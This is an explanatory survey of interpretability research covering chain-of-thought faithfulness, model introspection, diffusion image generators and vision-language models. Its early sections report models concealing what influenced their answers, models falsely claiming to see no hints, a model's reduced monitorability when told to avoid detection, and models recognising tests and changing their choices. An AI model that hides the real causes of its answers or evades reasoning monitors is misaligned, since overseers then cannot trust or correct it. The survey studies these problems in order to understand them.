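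Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and used more obvious hints, such as a statement that the answer is C. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Such a rate depends on which answers researchers count as having changed because of the hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions and mentions the hint on 50 of them, a rate of 25%. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the switches may be due to chance. If reruns without the hint suggest that chance explains 40 switches, and all 50 mentions are among the other 160, the rate rises to 31%.

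Lindsey and colleagues examined a model's internal computation during a similar test. They gave the model a problem that involved multiplying a cosine by 5, along with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4, and its text read like an ordinary calculation. The internal analysis showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8.

Sometimes a model's account of its reasoning is false, not just incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then gave answers that the hints had demonstrably influenced.

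How often this happens varies with the model and the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. That study used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which appealed to the models' tendency to agree with the user. Other work cited in *Lie to Me* suggests that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer the user sees. The rates of 25% and 39% come from models released in early 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026.

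### Is an unmentioned hint proof of a false account?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might lead a model to consider option C first, find a good argument for it, and choose C because of that argument. The written argument would then be a real cause of the answer, and the account would be incomplete but not false. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but still consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

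How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A student can check a proof without knowing that a hint suggested it, but someone investigating why a model recommends one medicine over another needs to know whether the order of the options determined the recommendation.

Hint tests have another limitation, which also applies to most tests that edit the written reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's point that existing tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally. A hint test can show that an account left out a cause the researchers planted, but an account that passes the test may still be incomplete, since the model may have used something nobody thought to plant.

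### When the written steps do the work

A chain of thought can help produce a model's answer as well as describe how the model reached it. The larger gpt-oss model can pass information through at most 36 layers in sequence before it produces a token. Any intermediate result it writes becomes part of the input, so the next token's computation can use it from the first layer. Over 100 tokens of reasoning, information can pass through 3,600 layers in sequence. A model that can't multiply two long numbers in a single pass may therefore manage it by writing down partial results.

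If a model cannot solve a problem without writing down the steps, the text must contain at least some of what it needs. This is a reason to expect the written reasoning to matter most on hard problems. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made a related argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025).

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written steps by editing them. In the triangle problem, they could change the long side from 13 to 16 and let the model continue. If the model now gives a perimeter of 33, it used the written number. If it still answers 30, it got 13 from somewhere else, perhaps because it had memorised this common textbook triangle.

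Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran tests of this kind on Claude models. According to *Lie to Me*, they cut the models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports that models could often still reach the right answer after such changes. Similar mismatches occur in unedited reasoning. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that miscalculates a shape's long side as 16 and later uses 13 when adding up the sides, without mentioning the correction.

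Cutting the reasoning short is the weaker of these tests because of overdetermination, which also complicates ablation. A model that could answer the triangle question from memory would still answer 30 without its reasoning, but it might use the reasoning when it is there. *Lie to Me* also reports that a model's faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, so a test on easy questions provides little evidence about faithfulness on hard ones.

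Even if every written step is necessary, the text explains only how one step leads to the next. It doesn't explain why the model chose that method or how it carried out each step. If Haiku had written "6 + 9 = 15" before answering, the 15 could have been a real cause of the answer, but Haiku would still have needed some unwritten way to add 6 and 9.

### Can a model report on its own activations?

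In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models could accurately report internal states that he had set himself. He added a direction representing a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, among the best models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. When it succeeded, it detected the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it can't have inferred this from its own text.

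That is evidence of a real but unreliable link between some activations and what the model writes about them. The model failed more often than it succeeded. Naming one inserted concept is also much easier than describing how several features combine to produce an answer.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal representations that a model can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the stream after the last layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts. The result for each layer is a matrix, J, which turns an activation vector h into a list of words:

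lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. Without J, this would be the logit lens. J corrects for changes of direction between layers, which can make the logit lens inaccurate.

The averaging separates what an activation means from how the model uses it in a particular prompt. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer "yes" if a text mentions Texas. In that prompt, the "Texas" direction makes "yes" more likely. Across 1,000 varied prompts, it will rarely affect "yes" but will often make "Texas" more likely, so the lens labels it "Texas".

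When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. The lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. When the researchers suppressed the representations that the lens picks out, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it had difficulty with more complex internal reasoning. So the model uses these representations in its reasoning and can also talk about them.

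A training experiment supports this. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the representations that the training had added.

The result gives some hope for self-reports, because a model could in principle accurately report the concepts in this small set. But most of its features are outside the set. The two addition paths in Haiku may be among the processes a model can't report. That would explain why Haiku described the school method instead, but this is a guess.

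The lens can also only identify concepts that are a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so the same activation can be split into token directions in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues choose splits that use only a few directions, but acknowledge that their limit on that number is somewhat arbitrary. The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings don't settle that question.

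### Less of the computation in the text

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes a decline in the model's monitorability, which is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing. Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. Its system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and says it holds for most output lengths.

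OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. The tests therefore don't show that Astra's ordinary reasoning is usually misleading, but they make the text weaker evidence because a reader who finds nothing suspicious in it can be less sure that there was nothing to find.

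Lindsey mentioned in December that Claude Mythos 5.2 had become better at solving problems without written reasoning. The argument that hard problems force a model to write down its steps applies only to problems it can't solve without writing them down, and there are fewer of these as models improve. A chain of thought can then be entirely true and still leave out most of what produced the answer.

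Changes in architecture could have the same effect. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. A network with 36 layers that ran them four times would do 144 layers of work in sequence before writing a token. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it wants to keep chains of thought monitorable, but also that its results show the need for methods beyond reading them.

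Anthropic already uses such methods in its safety tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behaviour and a judge scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. This approach can find reasons the model never wrote down, but the judge still has to interpret the internal readings. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Measuring that would require an intervention, such as subtracting a direction that represents being tested from the model's activations, as Anthropic did with Claude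 Sonnet 4.5.

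## What makes diffusion image generators hard to explain?

A diffusion model doesn't produce even an unreliable chain of thought, so someone who wants to know why it put a dog on the left of a picture can examine only the prompt, the initial random noise, and the network's activations. The model also generates each picture by running the same network dozens of times, and a given part of the network can have a different effect on each run.

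### How the picture forms

To train the model, a program takes a real picture, x₀, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises, so xₜ goes from the clean picture to almost pure noise. The network, or denoiser, receives xₜ, t and the picture's caption, and predicts the added noise, ε. Training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and ε (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*).

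If the network predicts the noise correctly, the program can recover the picture. Suppose ᾱₜ is 0.25, and a pixel has a value of 0.8 and noise of −0.3. The noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 0.3 = 0.14. If the network predicts −0.3, the program can work backwards to (0.14 + 0.26) / 0.5 = 0.8. If the network predicts −0.2, the program gets 0.63. The same error has a larger effect when there is more noise, and at an ᾱₜ of 0.01 it would shift the pixel by about 1. Because the first estimate can be this far off, the program mixes it with slightly less noise than before and runs the network again.

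Most research on explaining these models uses Stable Diffusion, a family of freely available image generators. Its denoiser works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, rather than on pixels. According to *Generative Models* (2026), version 1 compresses each block of eight by eight pixels into four numbers, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels goes from 786,432 colour values to 16,384 numbers. A decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. The denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again, with skip connections that carry information directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half.

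A separate text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and the denoiser receives these vectors through cross-attention. This works like attention in a language model, except that each position in the latent takes information from the prompt's tokens. The attention weights for the token "dog" across all positions form a map of where in the picture the network attended to that word.

To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, the program runs the denoiser twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one. It then combines the predictions:

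guided prediction = with prompt + α × (with prompt − without prompt)

If the predictions for one number are 0.5 and 0.4, and α is 6, the result is 1.1. The program therefore removes noise that the network didn't predict on either run.

### One picture, 100 passes

Generating a picture in 50 steps with guidance takes 100 passes through the denoiser. Basu and colleagues count 70 layers in Stable Diffusion's U-Net, so a full record of the process would include 7,000 layer outputs, plus those of the text encoder and the decoder.

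There are also many attention maps. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) is a larger model in the same family. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) studied its faster version, SDXL Turbo, focusing on four of the 11 blocks that take in the prompt. Each of the four has ten layers. Over the 50 passes that include the prompt, these 40 layers produce 2,000 maps for each word, or 20,000 for a ten-word prompt. Each layer also has several attention heads with their own maps, and the other seven blocks add more.

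Diffusion models and language models both need many passes, but each pass of a language model ends in a set of scores for the next token, so a researcher can ask what raised the score of a token such as "Austin". A diffusion model has no score for "dog on the left", so researchers have to choose something to measure in the finished picture, such as the area the dog covers or how well the picture fits the caption. A component may look important by one measure and unimportant by another. Basu and colleagues measured how well the picture fit the caption, using a score from another neural network.

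Some features of a generated image may be due to the random noise the model starts from. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) describes earlier findings that separately trained diffusion models often turn the same starting noise into nearly identical pictures. This happened even when researchers trained the models on parts of a dataset that had no pictures in common. If a dog is on the left because of the noise, the prompt can't explain its position. The model's architecture also matters. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports an experiment in which slightly different U-Nets started from the same noise, and concludes that each architecture produces its own distribution of images.

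Each step of image generation works on the result of the last, so an early change can affect everything that follows. If someone deletes "red" from "a dog with a red ball" to see what the word contributed, the new picture might show another dog in another pose, and comparing the two pictures wouldn't isolate what "red" contributed. In early tests for *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that even small changes to the input gave significantly different pictures. They also ruled out using gradients, which would have needed a backward pass for every pixel at every step, or about 7.9 million passes for 262,144 pixels and 30 steps.

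### Heat maps for words

Tang and colleagues used the cross-attention maps instead. Their method, DAAM, enlarges the maps for a word to the size of the picture and adds them across all heads, layers and steps. To test it, they made 200 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0, half from ordinary captions and half from captions with the nouns shuffled, and outlined the objects by hand. They scored each map by dividing the area it shared with the outline by the total area the two covered.

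The average score was about 61% for ordinary captions and 58% for shuffled ones. A map covering the whole picture would have scored about 20%, and a program trained to outline objects from text scored about 71%. People also rated maps for other kinds of words. They considered most of them at least fair, and rated the maps for verbs and adjectives higher than those for numbers and adverbs.

Tang and colleagues say that the ratings show the maps are plausible, which is a weaker claim than saying they are faithful. A map that outlines a dog well doesn't show that attention to the word "dog" at those positions produced the dog. Once a position begins to look like part of a dog, its vector may match the word "dog" for that reason, so the map could be showing where the dog already is rather than what produced it.

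In another experiment, they generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" while forcing the network to keep the original attention maps. The whole shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. The map for "rusty" had spread over the shed, which was a useful warning that the adjective would affect more than the shovel. But all three pictures had the same maps, so the maps can't explain how the pictures differ. That depends on the information the network took from each word.

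Adding up the steps also hides when the network used each word. Suppose that at one position, "dog" has a weight of 0.6 in each of the first ten steps and 0.1 in each of the next 20, while "grass" has 0.1 and then 0.35. Both words total 8. If the first ten steps settle the layout, "dog" may have determined what is there and "grass" only its texture, but the combined map shows the same total for both. Tang and colleagues found that every step helped the maps match the outlines, so adding them up makes sense for locating an object, but not for explaining how it got there.

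Recent work distinguishes between the time steps and attention heads that DAAM combines. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a tool that tracks each word's attention over time and shows the map for any given step. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) combines heads selectively, based on evidence that different heads respond to different visual concepts. Both show in more detail where in the image the network attended to a word, but attention is still not evidence of cause.

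### Where is the style of Van Gogh?

Basu and colleagues adapted the patching experiments that Meng and colleagues had used to find facts in GPT-2 XL. They added noise to the vector for a term such as "Van Gogh" so that the picture no longer followed the prompt. Then they restored one layer at a time from a clean run, at every denoising step, to see whether that made the picture match the prompt again. They did this for objects, styles, colours and actions.

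In the U-Net, the effects were spread over many layers, and the important layers differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer, which passes information between positions in the picture, mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. Restoring the cross-attention layers, which supply DAAM's maps, mostly had little effect.

Cross-attention still matters despite that result, because it is how the prompt gets into the denoiser. If a style depends on many cross-attention layers together, restoring one will have almost no effect while the others still deliver noise. Because Basu and colleagues restored each layer at all steps, their results also don't show at which step the layer mattered.

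In the text encoder, by contrast, only the first self-attention layer, at the subject's last token, had a strong effect, and this was true for all four attributes. Changing the weights there removed an artist's style from the model in under a second, about 1,000 times faster than methods that retrain it.

The denoiser receives the user's prompt only as vectors from the encoder. If an edit made the encoder produce the vector for an ordinary painting when the prompt contained "Van Gogh", the style would disappear from the pictures even if the denoiser could still produce it. The edit's success therefore doesn't show that the encoder stores what Van Gogh's paintings look like. As with the edits to GPT-2 XL, a successful change shows where someone can control a piece of knowledge, which may not be where the model stores it.

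The single location also depends on the model. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) confirmed it in two versions of Stable Diffusion but did not find it in SDXL, which combines two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a different kind of encoder. DeepFloyd's U-Net had no layer with a strong effect either. The paper concludes that the pattern occurs only in models that use a CLIP text encoder by itself.

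### When layout and style become fixed

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few features from a learned dictionary, allow finer tests than restoring whole layers. Surkov and colleagues trained them on SDXL Turbo, which can make a picture in a single step. They ran 1.5 million prompts and collected the updates that each of the four blocks made at 256 positions in the picture. Their main dictionaries had 5,120 features per block.

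They then tested whether the features affect the picture. In one case, they generated "a cute little pig with big eyes" and "a cute little bunny with big eyes" from the same noise, and moved features from the pig's part of one run into the bunny's part of the other. The resulting picture had traits of both animals. Across nine kinds of edit, features allowed more finely graded changes than neurons or whole activations did. One block was best for adding, removing or changing objects, and another for colours, backgrounds and style. The researchers tested only the 296 of 450 cases in which the original pictures and the automatic outlines had come out properly.

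Guidance makes such interventions harder to interpret. If a feature shifts the prediction by *d* both with and without the prompt, the difference between the two runs stays the same, and the guided prediction shifts by only *d*. Adding the feature in the run with the prompt and subtracting it in the other shifts the guided prediction by *d* + 2α*d*, or 13*d* if α is 6. Surkov and colleagues used this second method on SDXL because adding a feature to both runs weakened its effect. A feature may therefore seem to do nothing because of how the program combines the runs.

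Researchers can't see how features change over time in a model that draws an image in one step. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) therefore examines Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 50 steps, with separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end. The researchers used the features to predict where each object in the prompt would appear, and compared the predictions with automatically generated outlines of the objects in the finished pictures for 5,000 test prompts.

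In the first step, before the model's own estimate of the picture showed anything recognisable, the predictions scored about 0.26 on the overlap measure that Tang and colleagues used. Two equal squares get this score when each covers about 41% of the other. The predictions gave only a rough layout, but this was far more than a person could see in the noise. By the middle step, they had almost stopped improving.

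Tinaz and colleagues also intervened at different stages, with these results:

| Stage | Pushing an object into one corner | Adding a style to the whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| First 40% of the process | The object moved | The layout changed, but the style didn't appear |
| Next 40% | The object stayed where it was | The style appeared and the layout stayed |
| Last 20% | Only small details changed | Only small changes in texture |

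The layout was therefore partly predictable in the first step, but an intervention could still change it. A middle-stage attempt to move a book instead left the large book in place and turned a teacup in the target corner into a second book.

A feature label such as "cartoon" is therefore incomplete without the step at which it applies. It is unclear, though, how much the features themselves differ between steps. Surkov and colleagues found that the active features overlapped strongly from one step to the next, and that dictionaries from a one-step model still worked on SDXL's 20 steps. The same feature may have different effects on a blur and on a nearly finished picture, which would reconcile the two results. Tinaz and colleagues also matched features across their separate dictionaries by the similarity of their labels, so a failure to steer the style early on may partly reflect a poor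 match. They needed strong interventions to move objects, which they attribute to information bypassing the change through skip connections and the run without a prompt.

Researchers disagree about which stage of generation is more abstract. Kong and colleagues, whose theory relies on causal minimality, assign abstract concepts to the noisiest steps, which come first, and fine detail to the cleanest. Tinaz and colleagues consider style more abstract than layout, and style appears later.

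### Diffusion transformers and video

The best current image and video models have replaced the U-Net with a transformer, according to *AttentionBender* (2026). A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. It still runs at every denoising step, so the timing problem remains.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extends the method behind Anthropic's attribution graphs to diffusion image generators. Its graphs show that the prompt drives more of the computation in early steps and the emerging picture drives more of it later. The graphs also suggest explanations for some of the models' regular mistakes, and researchers can test these explanations by intervening in the models' computation.

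Heat maps may be less reliable in these models. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that some of a prompt's meaning moves from the tokens that express it to tokens of the template, the standard text that surrounds every prompt. A heat map for "dog" could therefore miss places where the network gets information about the dog from a template token.

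Video models are also hard to explain because they treat all the frames as a single block, so the first and last frames of a clip emerge from the noise together. If a ball rolls through a maze, the model doesn't have to work out the first turn before it draws the second. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) examined how a video transformer handles tasks like this. The transformer's early layers tended to focus on the background, and later layers contributed more to the task. In the example the paper shows, swapping activations one layer at a time had a particularly strong effect on the outcome at layer 21. This is evidence that the layer mattered, but it doesn't show how the model reached its solution.

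### Tracing a picture to its training data

Artists often want to know whether their work contributed to a generated picture. The direct test is to retrain the model without that work, but this is usually too expensive. Data attribution methods therefore estimate the effect of removing it, as *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) explains.

One such method, TRAK, uses gradients to compare how the generated picture and each training picture would change the network's parameters. A training picture scores highly if the changes are similar. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023), Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested how well these scores predict the effects of real retraining. They trained models on random subsets of the data and added up the scores of the pictures in each subset. Then they checked how well the totals ranked the models by their loss on the generated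 picture. A perfect ranking gets 100%, and a random one would average 0%.

The natural choice is to take gradients of the loss that the model was trained to minimise. This scored 15.5% for pictures generated by a small model. Zheng and colleagues replaced the loss with the squared size of the network's noise prediction, which ignores whether the prediction is correct. This scored 23.9%, although they call the choice theoretically unjustified. Its lead was larger when they used gradients from only ten noise levels instead of 1,000, at 16.2% against 5.1%.

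They had no satisfactory explanation for the improvement. A method can therefore do better on the best available test without anyone knowing why, which makes it hard to say when it will fail. Even the better score is low for a method that might be used to decide who gets paid. Dai and Gifford make a stronger claim in the title of their 2026 *Nature Communications* paper, "Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable", which is cited in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026).

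### A theory that predicts the picture

For one group of diffusion models, researchers can use the training data to predict the individual pictures a model generates, without examining any neurons. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) present the method in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*.

A diffusion model whose denoiser did its training task perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. At each step, the denoiser's best guess would be an average of those pictures, with more weight on the ones closest to the current noisy image. The image would move toward the closest picture, which would increase that picture's weight, until the two matched. Anything original in a model's output must therefore come from the denoiser doing its task imperfectly.

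Kamb and Ganguli attribute the failure to two properties of convolutional networks, an older design that processes pictures with small sliding filters. Each pixel depends only on a small patch around it, and the network applies the same rule everywhere, so it mostly has no information about where a patch is in the picture. They worked out the best possible denoiser under these limits, a formula that needs no training. It pulls each patch towards similar patches from the training pictures, and the result is a mosaic because distant patches can be pulled towards different pictures.

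Their simplest example has only two training pictures, one all white and one all black. Let white be 1 and black be −1, and suppose ᾱₜ is 0.5. If the values in a patch add up to S, the odds that it came from the white picture are

e^(2√ᾱₜ · S / (1 − ᾱₜ))

If the nine pixels in a patch add up to 0.5, the odds are about 4 to 1 for white, so the patch-based denoiser moves the middle pixel towards white. But if all the pixels in the image add up to −5, a perfect denoiser, which uses the whole image, would calculate odds of over a million to one for black. The perfect denoiser could only produce the two training pictures, while the patch-based one produces a huge number of black-and-white patterns in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch.

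To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and the trained networks the same starting noise, using datasets of small pictures of digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. For the better of two network designs on each dataset, the median match was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The formula depends partly on the networks, because they were used to measure the patch size at each step.

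The theory also explains why the trained networks sometimes drew trousers with three legs, a familiar kind of fault. Late in the process, each pixel depends only on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so two distant parts of a picture may each start to become a trouser leg without any information about how many legs there already are. The formula predicted three legs from the same noise.

The theory matches a U-Net much less closely when the network has self-attention, which lets distant positions exchange information. The median fell to 0.77, though this was still higher than the 0.48 for a formula for the perfect denoiser. In many cases, the network seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic that the theory predicted. Kamb and Ganguli leave a full account of attention to future work, and their theory doesn't cover models that work on latents.

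Researchers are now testing how far this approach extends. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) compares similar formulas with diffusion transformers early in training. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* argues from experiments with U-Nets that neither locality nor dataset statistics alone can explain the pictures, because architectural details also matter. The leading image and video generators combine attention with latents, so the exact theory doesn't yet apply to them.

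## What is lost when text and image models are joined in one system?

In an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder passes vectors to the denoiser. In a vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, an image model passes vectors to a language model. A person can look at the picture and read the answer, but cannot read the vectors passed between the models in the same way, because they are neither pixels nor words.

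### One patch on its way to the language model

Many of these systems use a small adapter to connect an image encoder and a language model that were trained separately. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) studies one such system, LLaVA 1.5. LLaVA crops a picture to a square and divides it into 576 patches in a 24-by-24 grid. Its image encoder, taken from CLIP, turns each patch into a vector. Attention can carry information from any patch to any other, so the vector for part of a car door may also contain information about the rest of the car.

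The adapter then converts each patch's vector to the same length as the language model's word vectors. The results, called visual tokens, go into the language model along with the vectors for the user's question.

A word's vector comes from a lookup table, so anyone can trace it back to the word. This readable meaning is lost when the adapter turns image patches into vectors. Neo and colleagues explain that the vocabulary words nearest to the adapter's outputs generally don't reveal any meaning, so the output for a patch of a car may not be close to the vector for "car".

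The way engineers train the adapter makes this unsurprising. They show the system pictures with captions and minimise

loss = −Σ log p(caption token | earlier tokens, picture)

The loss falls whenever the visual tokens make the right caption more likely, whether or not they resemble words. The adapter can therefore use any vectors that the language model's layers respond to correctly. A patch may also show something that no single word describes, such as the lower edge of a red door in sunlight.

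### The gap between pictures and captions

CLIP is meant to represent pictures and text in a common space, with a separate encoder for each. Training raises the cosine similarity between a picture and its own caption and lowers its similarity to other captions. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that picture and caption vectors nevertheless lie in completely separate regions of the space, a separation called the modality gap. All of CLIP's vectors have a length of 1, and the average picture vector is 0.82 away from the average caption vector.

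A simplified example shows how the gap can mislead. Suppose each vector has one component that everything shares, one that separates pictures from captions, and one for each animal:

| | Shared | Picture or caption | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a dog | 0.77 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Caption "a dog" | 0.77 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Picture of a cat | 0.77 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Caption "a cat" | 0.77 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

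The dog picture has a similarity of 0.68 to its own caption, 0.43 to the cat caption and 0.75 to the cat picture. A program that explains the dog picture by listing the most similar items in a mixed collection will therefore list the cat picture before the words "a dog". A search among captions alone still gives the right order, because the gap lowers every caption's score by the same amount.

Subtracting the caption's vector from the picture's can also mislead a researcher who wants to find what the picture contains that the caption leaves out. In this example, the result is 0.8 in the second column and zero everywhere else, which is only the general difference between pictures and captions.

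Closing a uniform gap between the image and text vectors does little to reduce the training loss. CLIP divides the similarities by a small number, τ, and turns them into probabilities with a softmax. Lowering every caption's similarity by the same amount, c, multiplies each term by e^(−c/τ), which cancels out. Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's training even favours a gap, since the loss rose when they moved the two groups of vectors closer together.

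Liang and colleagues found that image and text vectors occupy separate regions even in models with random weights. Each network they initialised placed its vectors in a different narrow cone, even when the networks processed the same data. A researcher who sees two clusters therefore can't conclude that the model has learned different concepts for pictures and text. When they almost closed the gap between the regions before training, it grew to 0.75 during training, compared with a final gap of 1.30 after an ordinary start, so both the starting weights and the training contribute.

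Researchers still disagree about the main cause of the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulates a case without the commonly suspected causes, finds that a gap remains, and attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including insufficient training and biased data, and notes that narrowing the gap after training may make a model perform worse. Researchers can correct for the gap before they compare vectors, but the corrected similarities are no longer the ones the model uses.

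### Removing the tokens where an object was

Even if nobody can read a visual token, researchers can test what the model loses without it. Neo and colleagues chose simple photographs, each with one small object of interest, and replaced some of the visual tokens with an average taken over 50,000 images. They asked LLaVA 1.5 to describe the picture or say whether it contained the object. The percentages are the share of correct identifications that the model lost.

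| Visual tokens replaced | Average number | Lost in descriptions | Lost in yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those covering the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% |
| Those covering the object, plus adjacent ones | 33.4 | 72% | 51% |
| Those with the highest gradient-based attributions | 40 | 49% | 36% |
| Random ones | 40 | 2% | 0% |

Most of what the model needs is in about 6% of the tokens, those on and around the object. The adjacent tokens matter because either they or the tokens on the object may contain enough information to identify it, the same kind of overdetermination that complicates ablation in language models. The attribution method was worse at finding the important tokens than choosing them by the object's location.

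The researchers kept only pictures in which the model failed to identify the object after they covered it with noise. This ensured that the model was using the object itself, but it excluded pictures in which the model could guess the object from its surroundings, such as a keyboard from the desk around it. The results may not apply to ordinary photographs with many such clues.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) ran a similar test on three models and also found that removing an object's tokens did more damage than removing the same number of random or gradient-selected ones. The models' ability to locate an object suffered more than their ability to identify it.

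Neo and colleagues also tested how information about the object reaches the answer by blocking the last token of the prompt from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours. Performance fell to 82% of its original level when they did this in the middle-to-late layers, and to 67% when they did it in all layers. The model can therefore read the object's tokens directly, but the information must also reach the answer through other tokens.

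### At which layer do the vectors become readable?

The logit lens, which converts a middle layer's vector into token scores, gives some readable results for visual tokens. In the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5, it produced "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", and "cross" for patches of a patterned sweater. But even at the best layer for each picture, it produced the correct word for only 23.7% of the patches that showed a large object. In a second model, Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%. The best layers were usually late in both models.

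Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders instead of the logit lens, which can miss information in early layers, in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model, and trained only a linear adapter between them. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so existing dictionaries of its text features still applied to every layer.

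Venhoff and colleagues measured how accurately each layer's dictionary of language-model features could rebuild the visual vectors, and how many features this took. They also had GPT-4o judge whether any of the labels of each picture's three strongest features, leaving out very common ones, matched something in the picture. All three measures levelled off around layer 18 of 26. They conclude that the visual vectors don't fit the language model's features in earlier layers.

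Visual tokens can have a readable meaning even when their vectors fit a layer's text features poorly. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared visual tokens with words in context rather than with isolated vocabulary entries. They ran almost three million image captions through each language model and stored the vectors for the words at eight layers. For each visual token, they then found the five most similar stored vectors from any layer. A visual token for a building, for example, matched "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories.

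GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words fitted the patch. It considered 68% of the visual tokens readable, averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied. The figure was 24% with the logit lens and 32% when the tokens were compared with the vocabulary's input vectors. That last method worked better in some models than in others, so the rule that visual tokens match no word has exceptions.

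The comparison across layers also helps explain what Venhoff and colleagues found. Visual tokens in the first few layers were most similar to words in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16. The adapter seems to skip the stage at which a language model computes a word's meaning in its sentence, and to produce a vector closer to the finished meaning. A dictionary for layer 1 would fit such a vector badly.

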